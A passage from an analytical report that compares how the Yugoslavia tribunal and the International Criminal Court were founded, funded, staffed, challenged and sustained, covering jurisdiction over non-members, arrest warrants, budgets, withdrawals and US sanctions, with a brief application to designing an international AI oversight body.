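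The court's defenders reply that the Rome Statute imposes no duty on the United States, which does not have to arrest anyone, hand over evidence or pay for the court. The treaty does expose individuals to prosecution, but they were already exposed, because any state can try a foreigner for a crime committed on its territory without asking that person's government. A group of states can therefore, they argue, agree to have a common court hold such trials for them. The United States itself belongs to treaties on hijacking and terrorism whose members may prosecute suspects from states outside the treaty.

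This reply is strong, but it leaves two difficulties. A government can bargain with another government that is holding its soldier, perhaps by offering to try him at home, but it has less to offer an international prosecutor. More importantly, a state cannot hand over a power it does not have. International law gives a serving president immunity from the courts of other countries, so Ukraine, for example, could not ordinarily try a serving Russian president. The ICC's judges have held that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but Russia and the United States disagree. The case for jurisdiction is therefore stronger against an ordinary soldier than against a head of state.

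Some member states seem to see the same difference. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that the court's power over the serving leaders of non-member states could be clarified, though members had no concrete plans to amend the statute. Member states had already accepted the American position for the crime of aggression. Under rules agreed in 2010, the ICC cannot try nationals of non-member states for that crime unless the Security Council refers the situation.

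### Putin, Netanyahu and Duterte

In March 2023 the ICC's judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was then a member, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration. The warrant complicated some of Putin's travel. That August, he took part by video in a summit in South Africa, a member state that would have had a duty to arrest him if he had attended in person.

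Mongolia is also a member, but in September 2024 it welcomed Putin with a ceremony instead of arresting him. A government spokesperson pointed to Mongolia's dependence on its neighbours, Russia and China, for fuel and electricity. Mongolia also argued that Putin had immunity as a head of state. The judges rejected this argument, ruled in October that Mongolia had failed in its duty to arrest him, and referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties. The Assembly can criticise a member but cannot impose economic sanctions, so offending Russia could have harmed Mongolia far more than offending the court.

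In November 2024 the judges issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, for alleged crimes in Gaza, including using starvation as a method of warfare. Israel is not a member, but Palestine joined in 2015, so the court based its jurisdiction on where the alleged crimes took place. Israel denies that Palestine is a state that could give the court this power. Hungary, then a member, welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it would leave the court. It has since reversed that decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026). Hungary did not depend on Israel for its energy, so members must sometimes fail to make arrests for reasons other than economic weakness, such as siding with the suspect.

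No state has arrested Putin or Netanyahu. The court has had more success with Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, whose trial opened on 30 November 2026. He faces three charges of crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs (Corder, 2026, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*). The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors describe as a sample. Police put the deaths during his presidency at more than 6,000, and human-rights groups put them at up to 30,000. Duterte denies having authorised unlawful killings.

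The Philippines left the ICC in March 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. The charges against Duterte therefore cover only alleged crimes up to that date. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had earlier said that his government would not help the court, but his alliance with the Duterte family had since collapsed. He presented the arrest as cooperation with Interpol.

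Mongolia did not arrest Putin even though it was a member of the court, and the Philippines arrested Duterte after it had left. The court could charge Duterte only because the Philippines had once been a member, but membership did not determine whether police would arrest him. Duterte, like Milošević, had lost power, and a rival government had reason to give him up.

### Reaching the great powers

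The ICTY once had formal power over citizens of three permanent members of the Security Council. American, British and French aircraft took part in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia from March to June 1999, and the tribunal's statute covered war crimes committed there by anyone. After many requests for an investigation, the prosecutor set up a committee to advise on whether to open one.

The committee recommended against it in the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*. It estimated from Yugoslav documents that the bombing had killed about 495 civilians, and it found no evidence to support charges of genocide or crimes against humanity. It also reviewed individual incidents, including attacks on a passenger train, a refugee convoy and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It concluded that in every case either the law was unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence to charge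 senior people, or to charge junior people with especially serious crimes. According to Amnesty International, Prosecutor Carla Del Ponte told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the recommendation.

The committee may well have been right about genocide and crimes against humanity, but its conclusions on individual attacks are less convincing because of how it gathered evidence. It worked only from documents, without visiting Yugoslavia or speaking to anyone who had planned or flown the missions. It tended to assume that NATO's press statements were reliable. When the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about specific incidents, NATO took three months to send a general reply that did not address those incidents. The committee noted this but still recommended closing the matter.

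The prosecutor could have opened an investigation and asked the judges to order individual NATO states to produce documents, as the Blaškić ruling allowed. But the tribunal relied on NATO troops to arrest its suspects and on NATO governments to pressure Serbia. The report does not show that this dependence influenced the committee. Even if it did not, a prosecutor who weighs the chances of getting evidence will tend to drop cases against states that withhold it, unless someone else can make them cooperate.

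The ICTY already existed when the NATO bombing began, but the Council cannot create a tribunal at all if a permanent member vetoes the resolution. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A year later Malaysia, acting for the five countries conducting the criminal investigation, asked the Council to create a tribunal under Chapter VII. Eleven members voted in favour and Angola, China and Venezuela abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Tribunal for Malaysia Airlines Crash*.

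Russia's delegate, Vitaly Churkin, argued that the Council's earlier resolution on the crash had not called it a threat to international peace. He also complained that tribunals like the one for Yugoslavia were expensive, and that nobody had demanded one when Ukraine and the United States shot down airliners. His first argument was weak, because the Council can make an Article 39 finding at any time, but Russia could use its veto without a good legal argument. Venezuela's delegate went further, saying that the Council had no mandate to create a tribunal, 20 years after the judges in Tadić had ruled that it did. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of the killings, but in their absence.

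The ICC's members could give it jurisdiction over Russians in Ukraine without Russia's consent, and the warrant for Putin is the clearest example of the treaty's advantage over a resolution. The court has been less persistent with Americans. In 2020 its judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan, a member state, that included alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. The following year the prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave that part of the investigation low priority, citing limited resources and the gravity of crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State. As in the NATO case, prosecutors had jurisdiction over Americans but charged none, though Khan's reasons differed from the NATO committee's.

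The ICC's ability to charge nationals of a great power that refuses to join also depends on where the conduct takes place. The court could charge Russians over Russia's actions in Ukraine because Ukraine had consented to its jurisdiction. No other state can consent to an AI oversight body inspecting or restraining what a great power does at home. The body's founders would need the great power to join their treaty, or at least not to veto their resolution.

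## How much time and money each route took

When Boutros-Ghali advised the Council against a treaty in 1993, his first objection was that it would take too long. The ICC's history supports this objection, because eight years passed between the International Law Commission's draft and the court's legal existence. The Yugoslavia tribunal existed three months after the Council decided to create it. But it then took almost four years to reach its first verdict after a trial, and it had no defendant for nearly two of those years.

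### Two timelines

| Step | ICTY | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| First decision or draft | 22 February 1993 (resolution 808) | July 1994 (the Commission's draft) |
| Founding text adopted | 25 May 1993 (resolution 827) | 17 July 1998 (Rome Statute) |
| Legal existence | 25 May 1993 | 1 July 2002 |
| Judges in office | 17 November 1993 | 11 March 2003 |
| Prosecutor at work | 15 August 1994 | 16 June 2003 |
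| First defendant in custody | 24 April 1995 | 17 March 2006 |
| First trial opens | 7 May 1996 | 26 January 2009 |
| First verdict after a trial | 7 May 1997 | 14 March 2012 |
| From first step to verdict | 4 years 2 months | 17 years 8 months |
| From legal existence to verdict | 3 years 11 months | 9 years 8 months |

The ICTY reached a verdict about thirteen and a half years faster than the ICC. The resolution clearly saved nearly eight of those years, the part of the difference that arose before the ICC legally existed. It did not help the tribunal find a prosecutor, which took almost 15 months after the tribunal's founding, whereas the ICC had one within a year.

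The remaining difference of nearly six years is harder to explain. The Rwanda tribunal, which the Council created in November 1994, also took almost four years to deliver its first judgment, so the ICTY's pace was not exceptional. But three courts are too few to separate the effect of the legal basis from the effects of their other differences. For example, the Council told the prosecutors of both ad hoc tribunals which conflict to investigate, while the ICC's prosecutor had to wait for a referral or choose where to begin.

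### Why the tribunal could not start at once

Resolution 827 created an institution with no staff. The General Assembly elected eleven judges in September 1993. They had to write their own rules of procedure, which they adopted in February 1994.

Appointing the prosecutor took longer because the Council wanted consensus. Its members could not agree on Boutros-Ghali's first choice, the law professor Cherif Bassiouni. In October 1993 they appointed Ramón Escovar Salom, Venezuela's attorney general, who resigned a few months later to join his country's government and never took up the job. The Council appointed the South African judge Richard Goldstone in July 1994.

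The tribunal was also short of money. Its budget was $276,000 for 1993 and $10.8 million for 1994, and the General Assembly at first released funds for only a few months at a time, which made it hard to recruit investigators.

The ICC's founders did some of this work while they waited for ratifications. Between 1999 and 2002, a preparatory commission of governments drafted the court's rules of procedure and detailed definitions of the crimes it could try, so the judges had rules to work from when they arrived. The treaty's eight years therefore include tasks that the ICTY had to do after its founding. The ICC's members still needed 33 rounds of voting to elect their first 18 judges.

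Both courts then needed a suspect, and both got their first from a willing government. Germany was already holding Tadić when Goldstone started work, but it had to pass a law before it could transfer him, and it handed him over five months after the tribunal asked for the case. The ICC's first defendant was Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Congolese government had asked the court to investigate, and it was already holding Lubanga when the judges issued a warrant.

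Tadić waited a year in The Hague for his trial, and Lubanga waited almost three years. The ICC has an extra stage in which judges confirm the charges, and it lets victims take part in the case. In June 2008 the judges halted the proceedings for several months because the prosecutor had obtained documents, most of them from the UN, on a promise of confidentiality and could not show them to the defence. Lubanga's trial took 204 days of hearings, although the charges concerned only the recruitment and use of child soldiers.

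Boutros-Ghali had named detailed negotiation as an advantage of treaties, and in Rome governments used the negotiations to add safeguards and stages that the ICTY's short statute lacked. These additions account for some of the time the ICC spent on the Lubanga case, though a treaty does not have to produce a slow procedure.

### How the UN paid for the ICTY

The UN funded the tribunal through assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments from its members. From 1998 the General Assembly split the cost equally between two scales, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Tribunals*. Members paid half on the scale for the UN's regular budget, which broadly follows national income. They paid the other half on the peacekeeping scale, which charges the Council's permanent members more and poor countries less. The United States paid about a quarter of the total. Donations made up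 less than 1 per cent of the operating budget, according to the ICTY's *Support and Donations*, and paid for extras such as exhumations.

By 1998 the ICTY's annual budget had reached $64 million, and the Rwanda tribunal's was about the same. Together they cost far more than all other international courts combined, excluding the European Court of Justice, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Financing the ICC*. The main reason is that states that sue each other pay for their own cases, while a criminal tribunal has to pay for its own investigations.

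Costs rose further as more suspects arrived. In its United Nations budget request for 2002–03, the tribunal asked for $224.7 million, including funding for 132 more posts, and planned to increase its capacity for court sessions by 20 per cent. The highest two-year figure was about $342 million for 2008–09, calculated from the United Nations request for 2010–11. The budget then fell to $180 million for 2014–15, according to the ICTY, which had 425 staff left by March 2016. These amounts exclude the tax that the UN deducts from its employees' pay.

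In August 2004 Kofi Annan reported to the Security Council that the two ad hoc tribunals together had more than 2,000 posts and cost over $250 million a year, equivalent to more than 15 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Annan accepted that complex trials are expensive anywhere, but thought the gap between the cost and the number of completed cases raised important questions.

UN members had a legal duty to pay, but many paid late or not at all. In 2004 the shortfall forced the ICTY to stop hiring and cut travel, according to IWPR's *Cash Crisis Threatens Tribunal Work*. The ICTY's president, Theodor Meron, warned the Council that the tribunal might be unable to try some high-profile suspects before its planned closing date. He complained that governments expected efficient work while withholding the money for it.

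A body that the Council created today would depend on the UN, whose money problems are now worse. In August 2026 the United States planned to pay the UN $725 million, less than a fifth of what it owed, according to The Express Tribune's *US to pay $725m towards massive UN debt* (2026). That puts its debt at more than $3.6 billion. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that the UN's regular budget for 2026 largely follows a proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent.

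### How member states pay for the ICC

The ICC's members split its costs according to the UN's regular scale, adjusted because many UN members do not belong to the court. The United States, China, Russia and India pay nothing, so Japan and the large European members pay larger shares than they would for a UN body.

Each year the court proposes a budget, a committee of elected experts reviews it, and governments then negotiate (Coalition for the ICC, *What happened at the 23rd session of the Assembly of States Parties?*, 2025). For 2026 the court asked for €197.5 million. The members approved €196.9 million, an increase of 0.7 per cent, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Verslag van de 24e zitting van de Vergadering van verdragspartijen* (2026). That is the latest approved budget, because the session that will decide the next one ends on 7 December 2026.

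The ICC's budget has risen by half since 2015, when it was €130.7 million. But members kept it between €147 million and €150 million from 2018 to 2021, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025). Unpaid contributions reached €40.7 million at the end of 2022, more than a quarter of that year's budget.

Arrears have fallen since then. On 29 October 2025 members owed €29.7 million, two-thirds of it from earlier years, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the arrears of States Parties* (2025). Thirty states were more than a year behind, and one had been in arrears for nearly two decades.

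A member that owes at least two full years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, and 13 members then owed that much. The penalty had become weak because the Assembly restored the vote almost automatically when a state asked. It granted all nine requests to vote at a special session in July 2025. In December 2025 it adopted criteria intended to end this practice.

By 30 April 2026 the International Criminal Court had received about 94 per cent of that year's contributions and had no cash shortage, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026). In 2025 the court had asked members to pay early in case American sanctions interrupted its finances. Members also decided to increase its emergency fund from €5.4 million to €10 million. The fund has mattered more since 9 October 2026, when the United States imposed sanctions on the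 court itself, as its president, Akane, told the General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* (2026).

The ICC's prosecutor also relies on gifts more than the ICTY did. By the end of 2025 governments had pledged €40.3 million to a trust fund for the prosecutor's technology and specialist work. They also lend staff. Of the 126 experts confirmed since 2022, 112 came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes Canada and Australia. The budget committee expects this help to decline, leaving the regular budget to pay for things like software licences.

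Compulsory contributions gave both courts a fairly regular income. Every UN member, including the United States, had to contribute to the ICTY, but its funding suffered when large contributors fell behind on their payments. The ICC has fewer contributors, but they chose to join, and by 2026 they were paying more promptly than the UN's largest debtor.

### Cost per person tried

Critics of international courts often divide a court's total cost by the number of people it tried. For the ICTY, the calculation starts with its budgets up to 2015, not adjusted for inflation.

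| Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2005 | Nearly $1,000 million | IWPR |
| 2006–07 | Over $250 million | IWPR |
| 2008–09 | $342 million | United Nations |
| 2010–15 | $717 million | ICTY |
| Total | About $2,300 million | |

The first two amounts come from IWPR's *Uncertain Future for War Crimes Tribunals*. The tribunal charged 161 people and convicted or acquitted 111 of them. Dividing the $2.3 billion total by 111 gives about $21 million per person. The true figure is slightly higher because the total leaves out the tribunal's last two years.

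The ICC's figure is far higher, at about €172 million for each person. Its budgets from 2015 to 2025 add up to €1,719 million, again without adjustment for inflation. In those years its trial judges gave verdicts on ten people charged with war crimes or crimes against humanity, from the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 to the Sudanese militia leader Ali Abd-Al-Rahman in 2025. These averages do not show that a treaty court costs eight times as much as one created by resolution.

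One reason is that each defendant counts as one person in the average, although cases differ enormously in size. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who admitted taking part in the Srebrenica killings, pleaded guilty, and the ICTY sentenced him in 1996 without a trial. Ratko Mladić's trial took 530 days. The tribunal and the Serb authorities spent about €2 million on his lawyers, travel and other support, according to Detektor (2017), a Bosnian news site.

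The total also includes work on people the courts never judged. Slobodan Milošević died in 2006, four years into his trial, so the trial's cost raises the average although he is not among the 111. The ICC has spent money investigating Putin and Netanyahu, whom no state has arrested. An ICC investigation that prompts a government to hold its own trial may be a success, but it raises the ICC's cost per person.

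Much of the cost does not depend on the number of defendants. Staff take up about 73 per cent of the ICC's regular budget. The Registry, which runs the courtrooms, protects witnesses and provides security, received €99.3 million in 2025, half of the total. One more case adds much less than the average cost per case. In 2024 the court estimated that unforeseen work on three cases would cost an extra €2.66 million that year, but it spent only €1.09 million.

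The ICC would have many of these costs even if a Security Council resolution had created it. It follows the UN's pay system, so choosing a treaty did not make staff cheaper. The gap between the averages mostly reflects how many suspects each court obtained, and the ICTY got most of its suspects because NATO troops and the EU helped.

### Whether fatigue with ad hoc tribunals helped the ICC

For each ad hoc tribunal, governments had to agree on a statute, elect judges, find a prosecutor and raise money. In the 1990s diplomats began talking about "tribunal fatigue". A permanent court would have to be set up only once. Security Council Report's *The Rule of Law* (2015) says the two tribunals helped renew interest in creating one.

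The General Assembly had asked for a draft statute for an international criminal court before either tribunal existed, and the International Law Commission finished it before the ICTY's prosecutor started work. Fatigue with the tribunals therefore cannot explain how the project began. The tribunals' most expensive years came well after the Rome conference.

The prospect of saving money may have helped persuade governments during the negotiations for a permanent court. The Humanitarian Practice Network reported an estimate that such a court would most likely cost $30–60 million a year, less than either ad hoc tribunal cost in 1998. The estimate was too low, since the ICC now costs more than three times the top of that range, while American prices have only about doubled. The tribunals may also have encouraged governments by showing that an international court could work at all, and it is difficult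 to tell how much each consideration mattered.

There is better evidence that fatigue discouraged the Council from creating more tribunals on the same terms. When it backed a court for Sierra Leone, it insisted on voluntary funding despite the Secretary-General's protests, and the court kept running out of money. The Council also made the Secretary-General cut the planned budget, which, according to Security Council Report, left the court with only one trial chamber at first and slowed its work. Carla Del Ponte, the ICTY's prosecutor, told a seminar in Finland that "justice is not a fast food chain", complaining about similar pressure on her own tribunal.

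By 2015, Security Council Report thought that Council members would be particularly reluctant to create another ad hoc tribunal because of the cost. Referring cases to the ICC was cheaper for them. When the Council referred the conflicts in Darfur and Libya to the court, it left the ICC's members to pay for the investigations. China, Russia and the United States had voted for those referrals or let them pass, but they owed nothing because they were not ICC members.

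## How long each court lasts and who can end it

The trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted, in paragraph 20 of their ruling on Tadić's challenge, that the Security Council could abolish the tribunal "in midstream". The Council never did this. In 2003 it set deadlines for closing the tribunal, and it let the remaining trials finish before the tribunal closed on 31 December 2017.

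The Council cannot abolish the ICC, because the court's members founded it by treaty. But those members can leave, and the United States, which never joined, can punish the people and companies the court depends on.

### How the Council closed the Yugoslavia tribunal

The ICTY's judges began planning its closure in 2000, and two years later the Council endorsed the outline of their plan, which became known as the completion strategy. In resolution 1503, of 28 August 2003, the Council called on the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals to finish their investigations by the end of 2004, their trials by the end of 2008 and all their work in 2010. To meet these deadlines, the tribunals would concentrate on senior suspects and leave the others to national courts.

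In resolution 1534, of 26 March 2004, the Council asked the judges to ensure that new indictments focused on the most senior leaders. It also told each tribunal's president and prosecutor to report on their progress every six months. The ICTY's judges then changed their rules so that a group of senior judges would screen each new indictment and reject it if the suspect did not seem important enough. The tribunal sent ten people it had already charged to courts in Bosnia, two to Croatia and one to Serbia. The Council had influenced whom the tribunal would try, though it had not interfered in any trial. This influence probably limited the tribunal's independence more than the remote chance of sudden abolition did.

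The prosecutor finished the indictments more or less on time. The tribunal missed the other two dates by years, mainly because its best-known suspects were still free. Serbia arrested Mladić in May 2011, five months after the tribunal was due to finish all its work. If the Council had insisted on 2010, he could have avoided a trial in The Hague by hiding until then. But the Council had worded the dates as requests, and in December 2010 it moved the target to the end of 2014. The tribunal missed that date too. It convicted Mladić of genocide and other crimes on 22 November 2017 and closed less than six weeks later.

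### Why an expiry date matters

Resolution 827 set no closing date, so the Council could have ended the tribunal earlier only by adopting a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Lawyers sometimes call this the reverse veto, and it can keep a measure in force long after most of its supporters have changed their minds. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 without an expiry date. France and Russia wanted to ease them for years, but the United States and Britain would not agree, so the sanctions lasted until 2003.

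When a body does have an expiry date, a permanent member of the Council can end it by vetoing its renewal. The Council renewed the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea for about a year at a time. In March 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for another renewal, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force without the panel.

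Something similar happened with Iran. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions under terms that would bring them back unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, though they deny that it was valid. But monitoring the sanctions required a new resolution. Russia and China vetoed one in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026).

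The founders of a Council body therefore have good reason to leave out an expiry date, if the permanent members will accept that. In 1993 Boutros-Ghali avoided one by promising that the tribunal would last only until peace returned. The Council would decide when that had happened, so the tribunal could be temporary without a fixed closing date.

This protects the institution but not necessarily the people who work for it. The ICTY's judges and prosecutor had fixed terms, and during the tribunal's last decade the Council repeatedly had to extend them. Russia abstained on several of these extensions but did not veto any. If it had vetoed one, the tribunal would still have existed in law but might have had nobody to finish its trials.

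### The Mechanism's disputed survival

Some work had to continue after the tribunals closed, such as supervising long prison sentences, protecting witnesses and trying any fugitives whom police caught later. In resolution 1966, of 22 December 2010, the Council created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals to do this work. The Mechanism has branches in The Hague and in Arusha, Tanzania. It decided the last appeals of Karadžić and Mladić, who both received life sentences. In December 2025 it was still protecting some 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head Highlights Court’s*.

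The Council said the Mechanism should be "small, temporary and efficient", but made its continuation the default. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Mechanism received an initial term of four years, followed by two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise". The Council reviews the Mechanism's work before each new period.

Russia has long wanted a closing date for the Mechanism. In December 2025 its delegate called the Mechanism's continued existence absurd because it had no trials left, although its judges had issued nearly 80 decisions and orders in the previous reporting period. The UN's internal oversight office also saw a problem. In February 2026 it found that the Mechanism's tasks remained relevant but that its structure was "no longer fit for purpose", and warned that, without a clear plan for finishing, the Mechanism might operate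 for longer than was justified. The lack of an expiry date makes a body hard to close for political reasons, but it can also allow the body to continue after it has stopped being useful.

By June 2026 Security Council members disagreed mostly about how quickly to close the Mechanism. They broadly agreed that it was never meant to be permanent, according to UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026), and the United States called for "a responsible and expeditious conclusion". The UN Secretary-General had proposed moving the archives and some of the work of helping national prosecutors to the UN Secretariat, and the Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, supported this.

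The Mechanism's judicial tasks are harder to transfer. Its president decides whether prisoners such as Mladić and Karadžić can leave prison early, as Latif (2026) pointed out in *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*, published in a Bosnian newspaper strongly opposed to the Mechanism's closure. The Mechanism had refused to grant Mladić humanitarian release. Russia's delegate called that decision legally absurd and inhumane, and demanded his urgent release. Latif feared that a different body might let Mladić go home to Serbia.

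The Mechanism had no closing date for Russia to rely on, but its prosecutor's term was about to end. In June 2024 the Council had reappointed Serge Brammertz until 30 June 2026 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Adopting Resolution 2740 (2024), Security Council Reappoints Serge Brammertz of Belgium*, 2024). In 2026 the Council could not agree on the statement that usually begins its review. Russia then used the negotiations over Brammertz's reappointment to demand a closing date for the whole Mechanism. China supported the demand, but most other members rejected it. Brammertz's term ran out, and according to Latif the Council had still not reached agreement by 27 July.

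On 3 July Russia's foreign ministry said that the Mechanism had ceased to exist as a natural result of its inefficiency, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД прокомментировали прекращение существования МОМУТ* (2026). Nine Council members disagreed, saying that it was still operating under its statute and the Council's resolutions, as a Cypriot news agency reported on 6 August (Γαραντζιώτη, *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού Ποινικών*, 2026).

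The nine had the better legal argument. Resolution 1966 keeps the Mechanism going unless the Council decides otherwise, and the Council had not decided to close it. Russia could reply that each two-year period is supposed to follow a review, and that the Council had not completed one in 2026. But if a missing review were enough to end the Mechanism, any permanent member could close it by obstructing the review, even though the resolution requires a Council decision to do so.

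Russia could have vetoed any resolution confirming that the Mechanism still existed, but it could not get enough votes to set a closing date. When neither side can pass a new resolution, the default in the existing one applies. The drafters of that resolution would have prevented much of this dispute by stating that the Mechanism continues even if a review fails, and that its prosecutor stays in office until the Council appoints another.

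### How a state leaves the ICC

Article 127 of the Rome Statute lets any member withdraw by writing to the UN Secretary-General. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the letter arrives, or on a later date if the state names one. The state must still pay any contributions it owes and cooperate with investigations and trials that began before its withdrawal took effect. The court can also continue to consider any matter already before it by then.

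Governments often announce that they are leaving long before they send formal notice, and some never leave. The table shows what happened in eight cases.

| State | Announced | Notified the UN | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | October 2016 | Cancelled in March 2017 |
| The Gambia | October 2016 | November 2016 | Cancelled in February 2017 |
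| Philippines | March 2018 | March 2018 | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | April 2025 | June 2025 | Reversed in 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger | September 2025 | June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |

The three Sahel states said in September 2025 that they were leaving with immediate effect, but under Article 127 the announcement had no effect until they notified the UN nine months later. Niger submitted its letter on 22 June 2026. ABC News' *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) explained, despite its headline, that Niger would remain a member for another 12 months. Niger accused the court of selective justice, but it also has its own reasons to want less scrutiny. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *International Justice Update* (2026) relays a Human Rights Watch warning that all three military governments face growing condemnation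 for atrocities by their security forces.

A vote in a national parliament does not count as notice either. In December 2025 Venezuela's National Assembly voted to repeal the law approving the Rome Statute. That may have made withdrawal possible under Venezuelan law, but the one-year period starts only when the government writes to the UN.

The year's notice gives a country time to reconsider, sometimes under a new government. The Gambia's new president cancelled the withdrawal that his predecessor had begun. A South African court ruled that the government could not withdraw without parliament's approval. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost an election in April 2026, less than two months before his country was due to leave. Hungary then reversed its decision, and Human Rights Watch urged the EU to use the reversal to strengthen support for the court elsewhere.

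The notice period also gives the court time to act. On 25 October 2017, two days before Burundi left, the ICC's judges secretly authorised an investigation there. Burundi therefore still had a legal duty to cooperate after leaving, but it refused.

The Philippines raised a harder question, because the judges authorised a full investigation there only in 2021, two years after it had left. Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late. The judges disagreed in October 2025. The prosecutor had opened a preliminary examination, an initial look at whether to investigate, before the withdrawal took effect, and the judges regarded that as a matter "already under consideration". This reading makes it hard for a government to escape the court by leaving once a preliminary examination has begun, but it depends on how broadly judges interpret that phrase. The drafters of a new treaty could avoid the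 argument by stating exactly what stage an inquiry must have reached to survive a withdrawal.

Even many departures would not end the court. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. But the court would lose contributions, and its jurisdiction over new crimes would cover less territory. By September 2026 a small but growing number of members had announced they would leave, according to PBS News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). US President Donald Trump has urged others to follow.

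### American sanctions on the court

The first Trump administration sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior staff in September 2020 over the investigation in Afghanistan. President Joe Biden lifted those sanctions the following April. In February 2025, after the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allowed new ones. His administration first sanctioned Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, then judges and both deputy prosecutors later that year.

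Sanctions of this kind freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans and American companies to do business with them. They also affect daily life in Europe, where many people rely on American payment and booking services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France.

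Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, reports that by 2 September 2026 American and Russian sanctions together covered the court's president, nine other judges, both deputy prosecutors, Khan and a staff member who was standing for election as a judge. The sanctions on that candidate could discourage other people from standing, so a government that cannot vote in the court's elections may still be able to influence who stands.

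On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. A temporary licence lets companies continue or wind down their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. According to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the State Department presented these months as time for the court's members to make progress on American concerns, above all the court's power over nationals of non-member states.

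Van den Berg reports that companies and individuals that provide services to the court will risk punishment after the licence expires. Sanctions on individual officials made their work and private lives harder, but the court could still pay its staff and buy software. Sanctions on the whole institution threaten its ability to do either. European banks may refuse to handle the court's money even if European law lets them, because they need access to the American financial system. The court could then be unable to use its members' contributions even if they paid on time.

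### How the members responded

For more than a year the ICC's members mostly expressed support. Their annual assembly in December 2025 refused to address the sanctions, according to Justice Info's *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room*. Laucci described their support as "cautious and minimalist". In September 2026 he complained that none had committed to a case at the International Court of Justice or a request to the Security Council under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which he considered the main legal responses.

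The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so a state that wanted to sue the United States there would need a treaty that gives the ICJ jurisdiction over the dispute. Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the Security Council suspend an ICC investigation or prosecution for 12 months, and renew the suspension. Suspending the Gaza case might remove one reason for the US sanctions on the ICC, but other governments would also learn that sanctions work.

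When the United States sanctioned the whole court, the Assembly's Bureau called the sanctions an attempt to impede the court's independent work. The ICC asked in a statement for the sanctions to be revoked, but it did not announce any countermeasures there.

The members' 2026 assembly runs from 30 November to 7 December. Van den Berg reports that when it opened, the members were working on a proposal for talks with the United States and expected to agree on who might lead the talks. Diplomats did not expect agreement on what reforms the court could offer. In public, the members played down the sanctions, although they had come to The Hague to discuss how to delay or soften them.

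The court's members could not meet Washington's main demand by April even if they wanted to. Under Article 121 of the Rome Statute, an amendment to the court's jurisdiction takes effect one year after seven-eighths of the members, 110 of the present 125, have ratified it. The founders made the treaty hard to amend, which now protects the court's powers against a sudden concession. It also leaves the members with little to offer quickly except promises or a change in which cases the prosecutor pursues.

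The members had already removed Khan, the prosecutor, on 24 July 2026, after allegations of sexual misconduct that he denied. Sergey Vasiliev, a professor of international law quoted in Justice Info's *ICC*, called this the greatest setback to the court's pursuit of cases involving major powers that are not members. He also pointed to Israeli efforts to influence the members' decision. A court needs some way to remove a prosecutor for misconduct, so the removal does not in itself show that outside pressure succeeded. But it left the court without an elected prosecutor less than three months before the United States sanctioned the whole court.

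### Whether a Council-created body would have been safer

A body created by the Security Council would have had stronger legal protection against American sanctions. The UN Charter requires the United States to carry out the Council's decisions, and a 1946 convention bars it from interfering with the UN's property and officials. The United States owes no such duties to the ICC, but sanctions on a UN tribunal would break both treaties.

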